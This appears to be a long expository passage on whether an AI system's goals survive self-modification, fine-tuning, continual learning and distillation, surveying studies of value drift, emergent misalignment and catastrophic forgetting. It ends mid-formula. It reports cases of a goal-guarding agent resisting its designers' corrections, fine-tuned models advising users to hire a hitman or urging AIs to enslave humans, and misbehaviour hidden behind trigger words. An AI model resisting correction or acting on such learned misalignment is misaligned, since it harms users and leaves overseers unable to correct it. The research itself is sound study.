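Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

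where Q₁(h, a) is the expected value of taking action a after h, judged by the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but by its original standard it will always act as well as if it had never done so. The proof works step by step. If a new policy would act worse in some situation that might arise, adopting it would lower the expected value, so an agent that chooses optimally would not adopt it.

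Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties.

The theorem holds only under demanding assumptions. The agent has to know what each self-modification would do, judge the future by its current utility function, and start with an optimal policy. Its observations of the world must not depend on how it has modified itself. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so it doesn't apply when someone else changes the agent, as when a developer fine-tunes a model.

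Everitt and colleagues also don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. They define a policy as a rule that takes the agent's whole history into account, so an agent that learns from experience with a standard algorithm follows one policy throughout. Its utility function is a fixed formula that learning doesn't change. The theorem therefore assumes a separation between goals and learning that present networks lack.

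The theorem shows that a certain kind of agent would have a motive to keep its goals, but assumes that it has the means. People often have the motive without the means. A nurse may sincerely want never to become callous and still become callous over twenty years, because no single shift seems to change her. Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep its goals while it learned would need a way to test which updates would alter them, and human developers lack that kind of test.

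Unlike a nurse, an AI could inspect its own weights and try an update on a copy before adopting it, so it might find a reliable test of whether the update preserves its goals. If it did, the fourth premise would no longer hold, and error-correcting codes would help by ensuring that the test ran correctly. But it is uncertain whether an AI would have a motive to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, may have an incentive to change their utility function, as the hedonistic chess player does.

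Successfully guarding a utility function creates other problems. If the original function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The agent may also keep its goals partly by giving up learning. If the designers intended the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the value it expects.

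### What the conclusion leaves open

The four premises support the conclusion that error-correcting codes cannot guarantee goal preservation, but they do not imply that a learning system's goals will drift. Many changes to a network's weights, such as reordering the hidden units, leave its behaviour exactly as it was. Many others may add knowledge without affecting what the system pursues, and training might even reinforce the original goals.

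The argument also does not show that any drift would be large or bad. The woman who began to care about animals changed her goals, perhaps for the better. Forethought allows that institutions with very different starting values might end up behaving similarly if they pursued philosophy far enough, for example if some moral claims are objectively true. Their values would then have changed a lot, but in a direction they might all endorse.

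The conclusion also applies only to systems for which the premises hold. It would not apply to a network with separable goals and stable concepts, or to one whose developers had a good enough test. For existing networks, the size and direction of any drift are empirical questions that researchers can begin to answer by training a model further and measuring what changes.

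## What further training does to a model's values

The simplest experiment is to take a model that already behaves well, train it on something harmless, and compare its behaviour before and after. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on programming problems, which have no obvious connection with values. They measured 15 traits, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, flatters its users, prefers outcomes that give it more power, and accepts correction or shutdown.

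They compared two methods of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program shows the model a problem x with a worked solution y and adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the solution and p is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. The model does best by reproducing someone else's solution token for token, so it learns the author's style along with the mathematics.

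Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't provide a solution to imitate. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem and a program checks them. In mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training program then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, which may be one reason this method changes its other behaviour less.

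The 15 traits and four models gave 60 measures, each averaged over the two tasks. Elcock and colleagues counted a measure as unchanged only if a statistical test showed that it had moved by less than five percentage points in either direction.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 32 | 47 |
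| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, the changes ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. The largest were in safety, factual accuracy and what the researchers call controllability, which includes power-seeking and accepting correction. Of the 60 measures, 28 improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same, so a developer who averaged them into one score could have missed most of the drift.

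All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. It became better at resisting jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also made up more facts.

The runs differed in more than training method. The supervised runs took about twice as many steps, at a learning rate two to four times as high. The reinforcement learning runs also included a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. Some of the gap may therefore come from gentler training. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run.

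### Behaviour that recovers and internals that don't

Elcock and colleagues also tested the models at intervals during training. Some traits got steadily worse. One Qwen model trained on mathematics was 7.4 points worse at following instructions at the first check and 11.8 points worse at the end. Other traits, such as flattery, worsened early and then partly recovered. Stopping training early is unlikely to prevent the drift, because much of it had already happened by the time the models had learned the task.

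The researchers gave the networks pairs of examples with opposite behaviour, such as a power-seeking choice and a neutral one, and recorded the networks' internal activity. The distance between the average activity for each kind of example measures how sharply a network separates them. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several traits, and the changes in distance correlated with the changes in behaviour. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for cooperating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

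However, the model's internal activity moved further from the original at every check during supervised fine-tuning, even when its behaviour was partly recovering. A model that has returned to its old answers may therefore be producing them in a new way. If so, it could still differ from the original on questions nobody has asked it.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers can discourage drift by keeping a reference copy, an unchanged version of the original model, and penalising the new model for giving different outputs. Training then minimises

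supervised loss + β × average KL(new model‖reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because KL divergence is asymmetric, it matters that the new model comes first here. The penalty can be large if the new model starts doing something the reference almost never does, but it is tiny if the new model stops doing something the reference did only rarely. This makes it much better at preventing new behaviour than at preserving rare old behaviour.

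Elcock and colleagues tried three values of β on two of their models. The figure for β = 0, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, differs slightly from the one above because they used a finer breakdown into 112 measures.

| β | Average size of change | Shifted | Unchanged | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
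| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty cut the drift by about half, and the internal distances also moved back towards those of the original. This is better than one might expect, because the training program calculated the penalty on mathematics and programming problems, not on questions about power or honesty. Even so, the penalised models drifted more than those trained by reinforcement learning.

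The penalty depends only on how far the new model's outputs are from the reference's, so it discourages good and bad changes alike. If the original model flattered its users and fine-tuning happened to stop this, the penalty would bring some of the flattery back. Elcock and colleagues found that beneficial changes shrank along with harmful ones as β increased. Without a test of goals, a reference copy lets developers choose how much a model changes, but not which changes it keeps. With a large enough β, the model would hardly learn anything.

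### Facts that come with values

Traits such as refusing requests are only loosely related to what people usually call values. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures cultural values more directly, using 60 questions on tradition, self-expression, individualism and gender roles. The model answers each question 20 times. GPT-4o then compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and judges, for example, which is more individualistic.

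The researchers found that values shifted after fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and law. In a separate experiment, they trained two Qwen models, one with 0.6 billion weights and one with 8 billion, on mathematics problems. On a scale where 0 means no change, the smaller model's values moved by 0.119 and the larger model's by 0.077. The larger model did learn from the training, as its score on a mathematics test rose from 52 to 58 percent.

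Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to hidden biases in the training data. That is plausible for law, but a few hundred mathematics problems seem unlikely to contain biases about gender roles. The training may instead have changed how the model writes. The judge could rate a drier answer as more secular and rational even if the advice is the same.

The researchers reduced the drift by rewriting the training texts to express different values and searching for the version that best combined mathematical accuracy with low drift. Drift fell to 0.078 and 0.044 with almost no loss of accuracy. But because they selected directly for low drift, the result is weak evidence about values that the 60 questions don't cover.

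Further training doesn't always move values this much. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the positions that models take on value-laden questions through the stages of training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions, and they persisted. Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Widely used preference data sets had little effect, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed sharply in values, preference training could override what the models had learned earlier. The amount of drift therefore depends heavily on the data, and a developer can't assume that another round of training will be either harmful or safe.

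### Narrow training with broad effects

Larger changes occur when the training examples are flawed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests.

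The model also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. In some answers it recommended that AIs enslave humans, and it advised a user who complained about their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times, and another model rated 20 percent of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

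Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the intention the examples seem to imply, and that insecure code alone is not enough to cause the effect.

The effect can be easy to miss. Some models gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions but gave some when asked to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data. Others misbehaved only if the user's message contained a particular trigger word.

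Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that narrow training can change many traits at once, but weaker evidence that it gives a model a new goal.

How common is the effect? In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published the broadest comparison so far. They trained eight open models on each of 13 flawed data sets and tested the results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. If a model showed some behaviour at a rate r before training and r′ afterwards,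 its score was

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is the share of the possible increase in deception that took place. A model whose deception rate rose from 60 percent to 80 percent would score 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the higher scores came from the bad answers rather than from training as such. Model size made no clear difference.

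Both extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights for each model, and they think these weights may have had little influence on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. They ran each combination only once and relied on AI judges, whose verdicts a single person checked.

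They also compared their results with those from the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. The eight questions indicated fairly well how much a model had changed overall, but not what had changed. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although the score for discrimination had risen to 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour.

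Low rates on the eight questions are also hard to interpret because training on harmless data can produce similar rates. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. The judge rated 5.9 percent of their coherent answers as misaligned, while an earlier study had found 4.0 percent after training on deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, as the paper concludes, or the test counts some merely odd answers as misaligned.

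The tendency seems to exist in some form before fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions that the bad behaviour depends on. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the model before any fine-tuning also produced broad misalignment.

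This is more selective than the KL penalty because it targets one known kind of change and leaves the rest of the network free to learn. Someone must first find the relevant directions, so it doesn't protect against kinds of drift that nobody has identified.

### What models resist

Other experiments suggest that language models resist change, which might seem to be good news for anyone who wants to preserve their values. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this property elasticity and compare a model to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiffest spring stretches least. In a model, each data set it has learned from acts like a spring, and larger data sets are stiffer. According to their theory, when a little further training disturbs the model,

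size of data set × change in KL divergence from that data set

is about the same for every data set. If a model learned from 100,000 times as much text in pretraining as in alignment training, its fit to the alignment data would suffer about 100,000 times as much. The derivation treats the model as an idealised compression program and assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, so such figures are only rough.

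To test the idea, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety fell faster once the unsafe training began, and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and models with more pretraining.

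The models therefore resist moving away from their pretraining, and the first values they lose are the ones developers added afterwards. Elasticity would help preserve those values only if the pretraining data already supported them. The experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights that are now several generations old, and the researchers had not established whether the pattern holds throughout a modern model's training.

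Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behaviour is just as easy to reverse. They trained some models to be safe and then unsafe, and others to be misaligned and then harmless. Both kinds quickly returned to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. A few training steps on harmless data removed most of the misalignment.

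They explain this with a formula for how a model's own habits affect the next step of training. In its simplest form, the pull towards aligned answers is

−p·c₊ + (1 − p)·c₋

where p is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The number c₊ describes how repetitive its aligned answers are. It is the chance that two tokens drawn from them at the same point will be identical, and c₋ is the same for its other answers. Suppose p is 0.9, c₊ is 0.5 and c₋ is 0.1. The pull is then −0.44, strongly away from alignment. If the aligned answers were more varied, with c₊ at 0.1, it would be only −0.08. The training data adds a push of its own, which may be stronger in either direction.

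On this account, a model that has learned to refuse with one stock sentence should lose the habit more easily than one that has learned many different ways to refuse. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the safety examples and found this pattern, even when the later training data was unrelated to safety. They could not directly measure the formula's quantities in a large model, so the experiments support the theory's general predictions but not its exact form.

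They also found that reversing a behaviour leaves traces of it. They took models that later training had returned to the same safety score and trained them on safe answers again. The models with more past safety training relearned safe behaviour faster. The same was true of misalignment, so a model that seemed aligned again could become misaligned after a few steps of bad training. Two models with the same test score can therefore respond very differently to further training.

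### What the tests measure

All these studies infer values from answers to test prompts, and the inference is often weak. *STONIC* (2026) points out that a standard values questionnaire, which asks people how they respond to short portraits of others, infers their priorities rather than observing them directly. The gap between what people say and what they do is an old problem in psychology, and language models have a similar gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves poorly predict their behaviour in concrete situations.

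Elcock and colleagues tested power-seeking, self-preservation and acceptance of correction with questions that had two possible answers, A and B. The score depended on which letter the model gave the higher probability. A model can come to give one letter a higher probability for reasons unrelated to power, and the tests never require it to act on its answer.

It can also be unclear which direction of change is an improvement. Elcock and colleagues describe corrigibility as accepting correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people, which most developers would want. Yet their table of measures marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better. The size of the drift they found is the same either way, but how much of it counts as harmful depends on which direction is better.

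*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses a design that could reveal a gap between stated values and choices. People and models fill in a values questionnaire and then choose between actions in several scenarios. Each test gives a profile of ten values, and the researchers calculate how closely the two profiles match. The scenarios are closer to real conduct than the questionnaire, but the choices are still hypothetical and have no consequences for whoever makes them.

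Refusal tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a separate trait from having good aims. The GPT-4o models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, but they also gave dangerous advice to people who hadn't asked for it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. A developer who looked only at refusals would have approved the models trained on insecure code.

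A better test of goals would resemble Brown and Young's, in which maze agents had to choose between objects in combinations they had never seen in training. If a language model made consistent choices across many unfamiliar situations, and the same choices after fine-tuning, that would be much stronger evidence than a stable refusal rate that its goals had survived.

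## Forgetting when a model keeps learning

A model that keeps learning goes through many rounds of training, and each round can undo something the model learned in an earlier one. Researchers call this forgetting. It can happen even in a model with two weights and two correct training examples.

### A model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model's weights start at (1, 0). Its first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which it already does. Its second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1), but with these weights it outputs 1.

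Training on the second task changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights fall by the same amount at every step until they add up to zero at (0.5, −0.5). The second answer is now correct, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) give the right answer to each. Training did not find those weights because the second example contains no information about the first task. Any two weights that add up to zero fit the second example perfectly, and gradient descent stops at the pair nearest to its starting point. Here, moving to that pair changes the weights less than moving to (1, −1) would, but does more damage to the old behaviour.

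### Elastic weight consolidation

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a 1999 review by Robert French, the network abruptly lost the ability to do the first set. McCloskey and Cohen saw the same abrupt loss in a second experiment, modelled on a classic study of human memory. The problem has been called catastrophic forgetting ever since.

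Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. It slows down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises

L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the i-th weight, θ*ᵢ is that weight's value after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. Each penalty term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

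In the two-weight model, the first task multiplies w₂ by zero, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. Training on the second task then minimises

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so the method finds the weights that satisfy both tasks. If the penalty held both weights equally strongly, with λ = 1, the method would settle at about (0.67, −0.33), and both answers would be off by a third.

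Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same difference in a network that recognised handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. When the penalty for changing a weight was the same for every weight, the network kept much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. When the penalty was matched to each weight's importance to the first task, the network learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with human-level play worth one point per game. Without the penalty, an agent's total stayed below one point, whereas agents with the penalty learned to play several games.

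The method rates each weight separately, so it can miss a solution that works for both tasks. Suppose the first task had been to output 1 for (1, 1) and the second to output 0 for (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) would satisfy both. But the first task depends equally on both weights, so both get springs, and with λ = 1 they settle at (0.5, 0), which is wrong for both tasks. The first task only needed the sum of the weights to stay the same, and separate springs can't represent that constraint.

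Results on language models are modest. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, compared seven methods on the same model and task sequences. With plain sequential training, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop to 28 points. O-LoRA had the smallest drop, at 9 points. It trains a separate set of extra weights for each task and discourages the sets from interfering with one another.

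### Rehearsal

Another remedy, rehearsal, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. If the two-weight model trains on its two examples in turn, the errors halve with every round and the weights approach (1, −1). Rehearsal also solves the version of the problem that separate springs cannot, because the old example constrains only the sum of the weights.

Developers often no longer have the old data, or can't use it for legal reasons. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can generate a substitute. They trained a very small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they had the model generate examples of its old tasks before each new one, and trained it on those examples too, it forgot nothing.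 Each round's examples come from the latest model, so errors could still accumulate over many rounds, as they can over generations of students.

Marek and colleagues also taught a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language for designing computer chips. For rehearsal, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text and let it write the rest. They then penalised the new model for predicting that text differently from the original model, and it kept almost all of its general knowledge. However, the samples they show are the openings of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a computer program. Text like this probably contains few refusals of harmful requests, so rehearsing it may do little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse them.

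Both remedies have this limitation. An error-correcting code protects every bit of a message, whether or not anyone considers it important. Elastic weight consolidation protects behaviour on the data used to calculate F, and rehearsal protects behaviour on the old examples. Suppose people also relied on the original two-weight model to output 0 for the input (0, 1), but nobody listed this as a task. Ordinary training changes that output to −0.5. Both remedies preserve the listed behaviour but change this output to −1, which is a larger error than ordinary training causes.

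Listing the third behaviour would not help here. A model that outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1) must output 1 for (1, 1), so no two weights satisfy all three examples. The same can happen in language models. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, which nearly filled its capacity. The model could then improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, however they set the penalty. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight had enough spare capacity to improve its Spanish without losing English.

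### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In tests by Elcock and colleagues, a single round of supervised fine-tuning changed models' traits more than reinforcement learning did. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar difference in abilities in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained models on one task and measured the average change on several others, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. The supervised models learned from answers written by a larger model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

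| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
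| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

To find the cause, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time. Removing the KL penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes made little difference in most runs. A simpler algorithm, which doesn't score answers against others in a group, caused about as little forgetting. The model forgot little because it trained on answers it had just written. Supervised training still caused severe forgetting when the model had written the answers before training began, but caused little or none when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data.

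Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. One of their networks had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network says 4 half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and 7 a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards the even answers. If it only removes the 7s, the network says 4 two thirds of the time and 8 one third, and the KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is about 0.4 bits. A supervised data set might instead label every even digit 8. The network would be just as accurate after learning this, but the divergence would be 2 bits.

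Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards arrives at the correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence. In their experiments, the divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting on digit tasks and 71 percent in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, it accounted for only 58 percent of the variation on the digit tasks. Chen, Razin and colleagues did not always find the link between KL divergence and forgetting in their own runs, so it probably does not hold in general.

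Even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that learning the demonstrations' style can shift the boundary between the classifier's right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, November 2026) argued that such comparisons had been unfair to supervised training, because researchers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task. On a tool-use task, they found that a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by about one point but preserved nine points of older abilities. They also revisited the case in which Chen, Razin and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, Llama trained on general knowledge. With other settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially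 no forgetting.

Careful settings don't always prevent forgetting. When trained on American bar exam questions, the best supervised model still lost 9.9 points on other tests, compared with 5.4 for a method that learns from the model's own answers. Developers also have to test the old abilities to find the right settings. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, but neither measure predicted which runs would cause severe forgetting. Most abilities declined together, so tests of three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) could stand in for tests of all nine. It is less clear that those three tests would detect a change in values.

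### Which examples weaken safety

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied safety in three models, each trained on general instructions, then school mathematics, then medical exam questions and finally reading comprehension. They suspected that some training examples damage safety much more than others, and that these can be identified by the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly they push on the weights.

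They first tested this on the general instructions alone. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1 percent of a set of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4 percent after training on the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 percent after training on a random fifth, and 5.8 percent after training on a fifth with gradients close to the median.

They compared selecting medium-gradient examples with other methods over the full sequence of four tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over tests after each task.

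| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium-gradient examples | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting medium-gradient examples did best on all three models, though the rates varied widely between stages. For Llama, the standard deviation was 17 points with selection and 22 without it. Task order also seems to matter. When Llama learned medicine before mathematics, the rate was 7.8 percent with random examples and 1.0 percent with selection.

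Elastic weight consolidation halved the rate for Qwen2.5 but hardly helped Llama. On a second, more varied set of attacks, Llama did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning (31.0 percent versus 27.8 percent). Bach and colleagues point out that the method protects weights that matter for tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for safety.

The most damaging examples had very short answers, about 12 tokens on average compared with 55 for the medium-gradient examples, and many asked the model to classify something. They were not about dangerous subjects. Chat models tend to write long answers, so a one-word target is far from what the model would have written itself. This fits the finding that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. Limiting each training step while keeping all the examples reduced Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2 percent, so what the model learned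 from the examples mattered more than the size of the steps.

Selecting training examples makes training take about 50 percent longer, and choosing those with the smallest gradients, the safest option, lowered task scores by one or two points. A developer who filters out short answers may also filter out the skill that the training was supposed to teach.

### Erased or suppressed

If a model stops refusing harmful requests after further training, its weights may no longer be able to produce the refusals, or they may still be able to but another response has become more likely. In the second case, the refusals should be easier to restore. Similarly, when a developer thinks training has removed a dangerous behaviour, the weights may still be able to produce it.

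One way to investigate is to measure how quickly a model relearns. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* mentions early experiments that used the method of savings, which compares the effort of relearning something with the effort of learning it the first time. The two-weight model shows such a saving. Starting from (0, 0), it would have an error of 1 on the first task. After forgetting, at (0.5, −0.5), its error is 0.5, so it has half as much error to remove.

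Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models recovered lost behaviour with little retraining, and one in which a carefully chosen prompt was enough. Recovery through a prompt is stronger evidence that the ability was still there, because prompting doesn't change the weights. The quick relearning of safe behaviour in the experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggests that the ability remained.

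The runs by Bach and colleagues also contain evidence of both outcomes. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5's mathematics score fell from 67 to 55 percent after training on medical questions, then rose to 65 percent after training on reading comprehension. The reading exercises are unlikely to have retaught it mathematics, so much of the ability had probably survived. But Qwen3's score fell from 77 to 44 percent and then to 40.

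Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss appeared when models had to write out an answer, as in programming or refusing a request. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less. The models may have kept their knowledge but become worse at using it. But the two kinds of test covered different abilities, so Joshi and colleagues leave the question open until someone tests the same abilities both ways.

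Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a behaviour survived. A two-weight model that happened to start at (0.5, −0.5) would learn the first task just as quickly without ever having been trained on it. A fair test compares relearning speed with the learning speed of a similar model that never had the behaviour. Restoring an old behaviour can also damage a newer one. If the two-weight model retrains only on its first task, its weights move to (1, −0.5), and its answer to the second task goes from 0 to 0.5.

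### When the target is supposed to change

Developers sometimes want an old behaviour to disappear, because the law has changed or because they have found a mistake in their own rules. Continual alignment means updating a model's values or rules of conduct in this way, repeatedly, while keeping the parts that are still wanted. Chen, Sun and colleagues summarise the aim as minimising

L_pref(θ) + λR(π, π_old) − γM

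The first term measures how poorly the model fits current preferences. R is the retention term, which grows as the model's policy π moves away from its earlier policies. M is an optional term for drawing on a stored record of past preferences, and λ and γ weight the last two terms.

Like the KL penalty, the retention term holds back wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. Suppose developers once wanted an output of 1 for some input and now want 0. If both terms are squared errors and there is no stored record, the loss is lowest at an output of λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 this is 0.5, which is wrong by both the old and new standards. With λ = 0.1 it is about 0.09, close to what the developers now want, but the term then protects every other behaviour just as weakly.

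For example, a hospital's model might refuse all questions about lethal doses. If the hospital then decides that pharmacists should get answers but everyone else should still be refused, the developers have to specify which refusals to relax and which to keep. They have to do this again whenever their standards change.

Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model loses a behaviour people still want, from alignment conflict, in which two current standards are incompatible. Most methods deal only with forgetting. Researchers have not settled how quickly new preferences should override old ones, whether safety rules should always take priority, or what to do when cultures disagree. There is no dedicated benchmark for such conflicts.

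The survey suggests keeping safety rules in frozen layers and putting changeable preferences in small added modules. Developers would still have to check whether the network still followed the safety rules with each new module, as they would with any addition to fixed weights.

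## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher

Distillation avoids forgetting in the original model, the teacher, because developers leave its file unchanged and train a new model, the student. But the student has its own weights and may behave differently from the teacher.

### The distillation objective

For an input x, the teacher gives each possible output y a probability P(y|x), and the student gives it Q(y|x). If developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to minimise

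−τ² Σ P_τ(y|x) log Q_τ(y|x)

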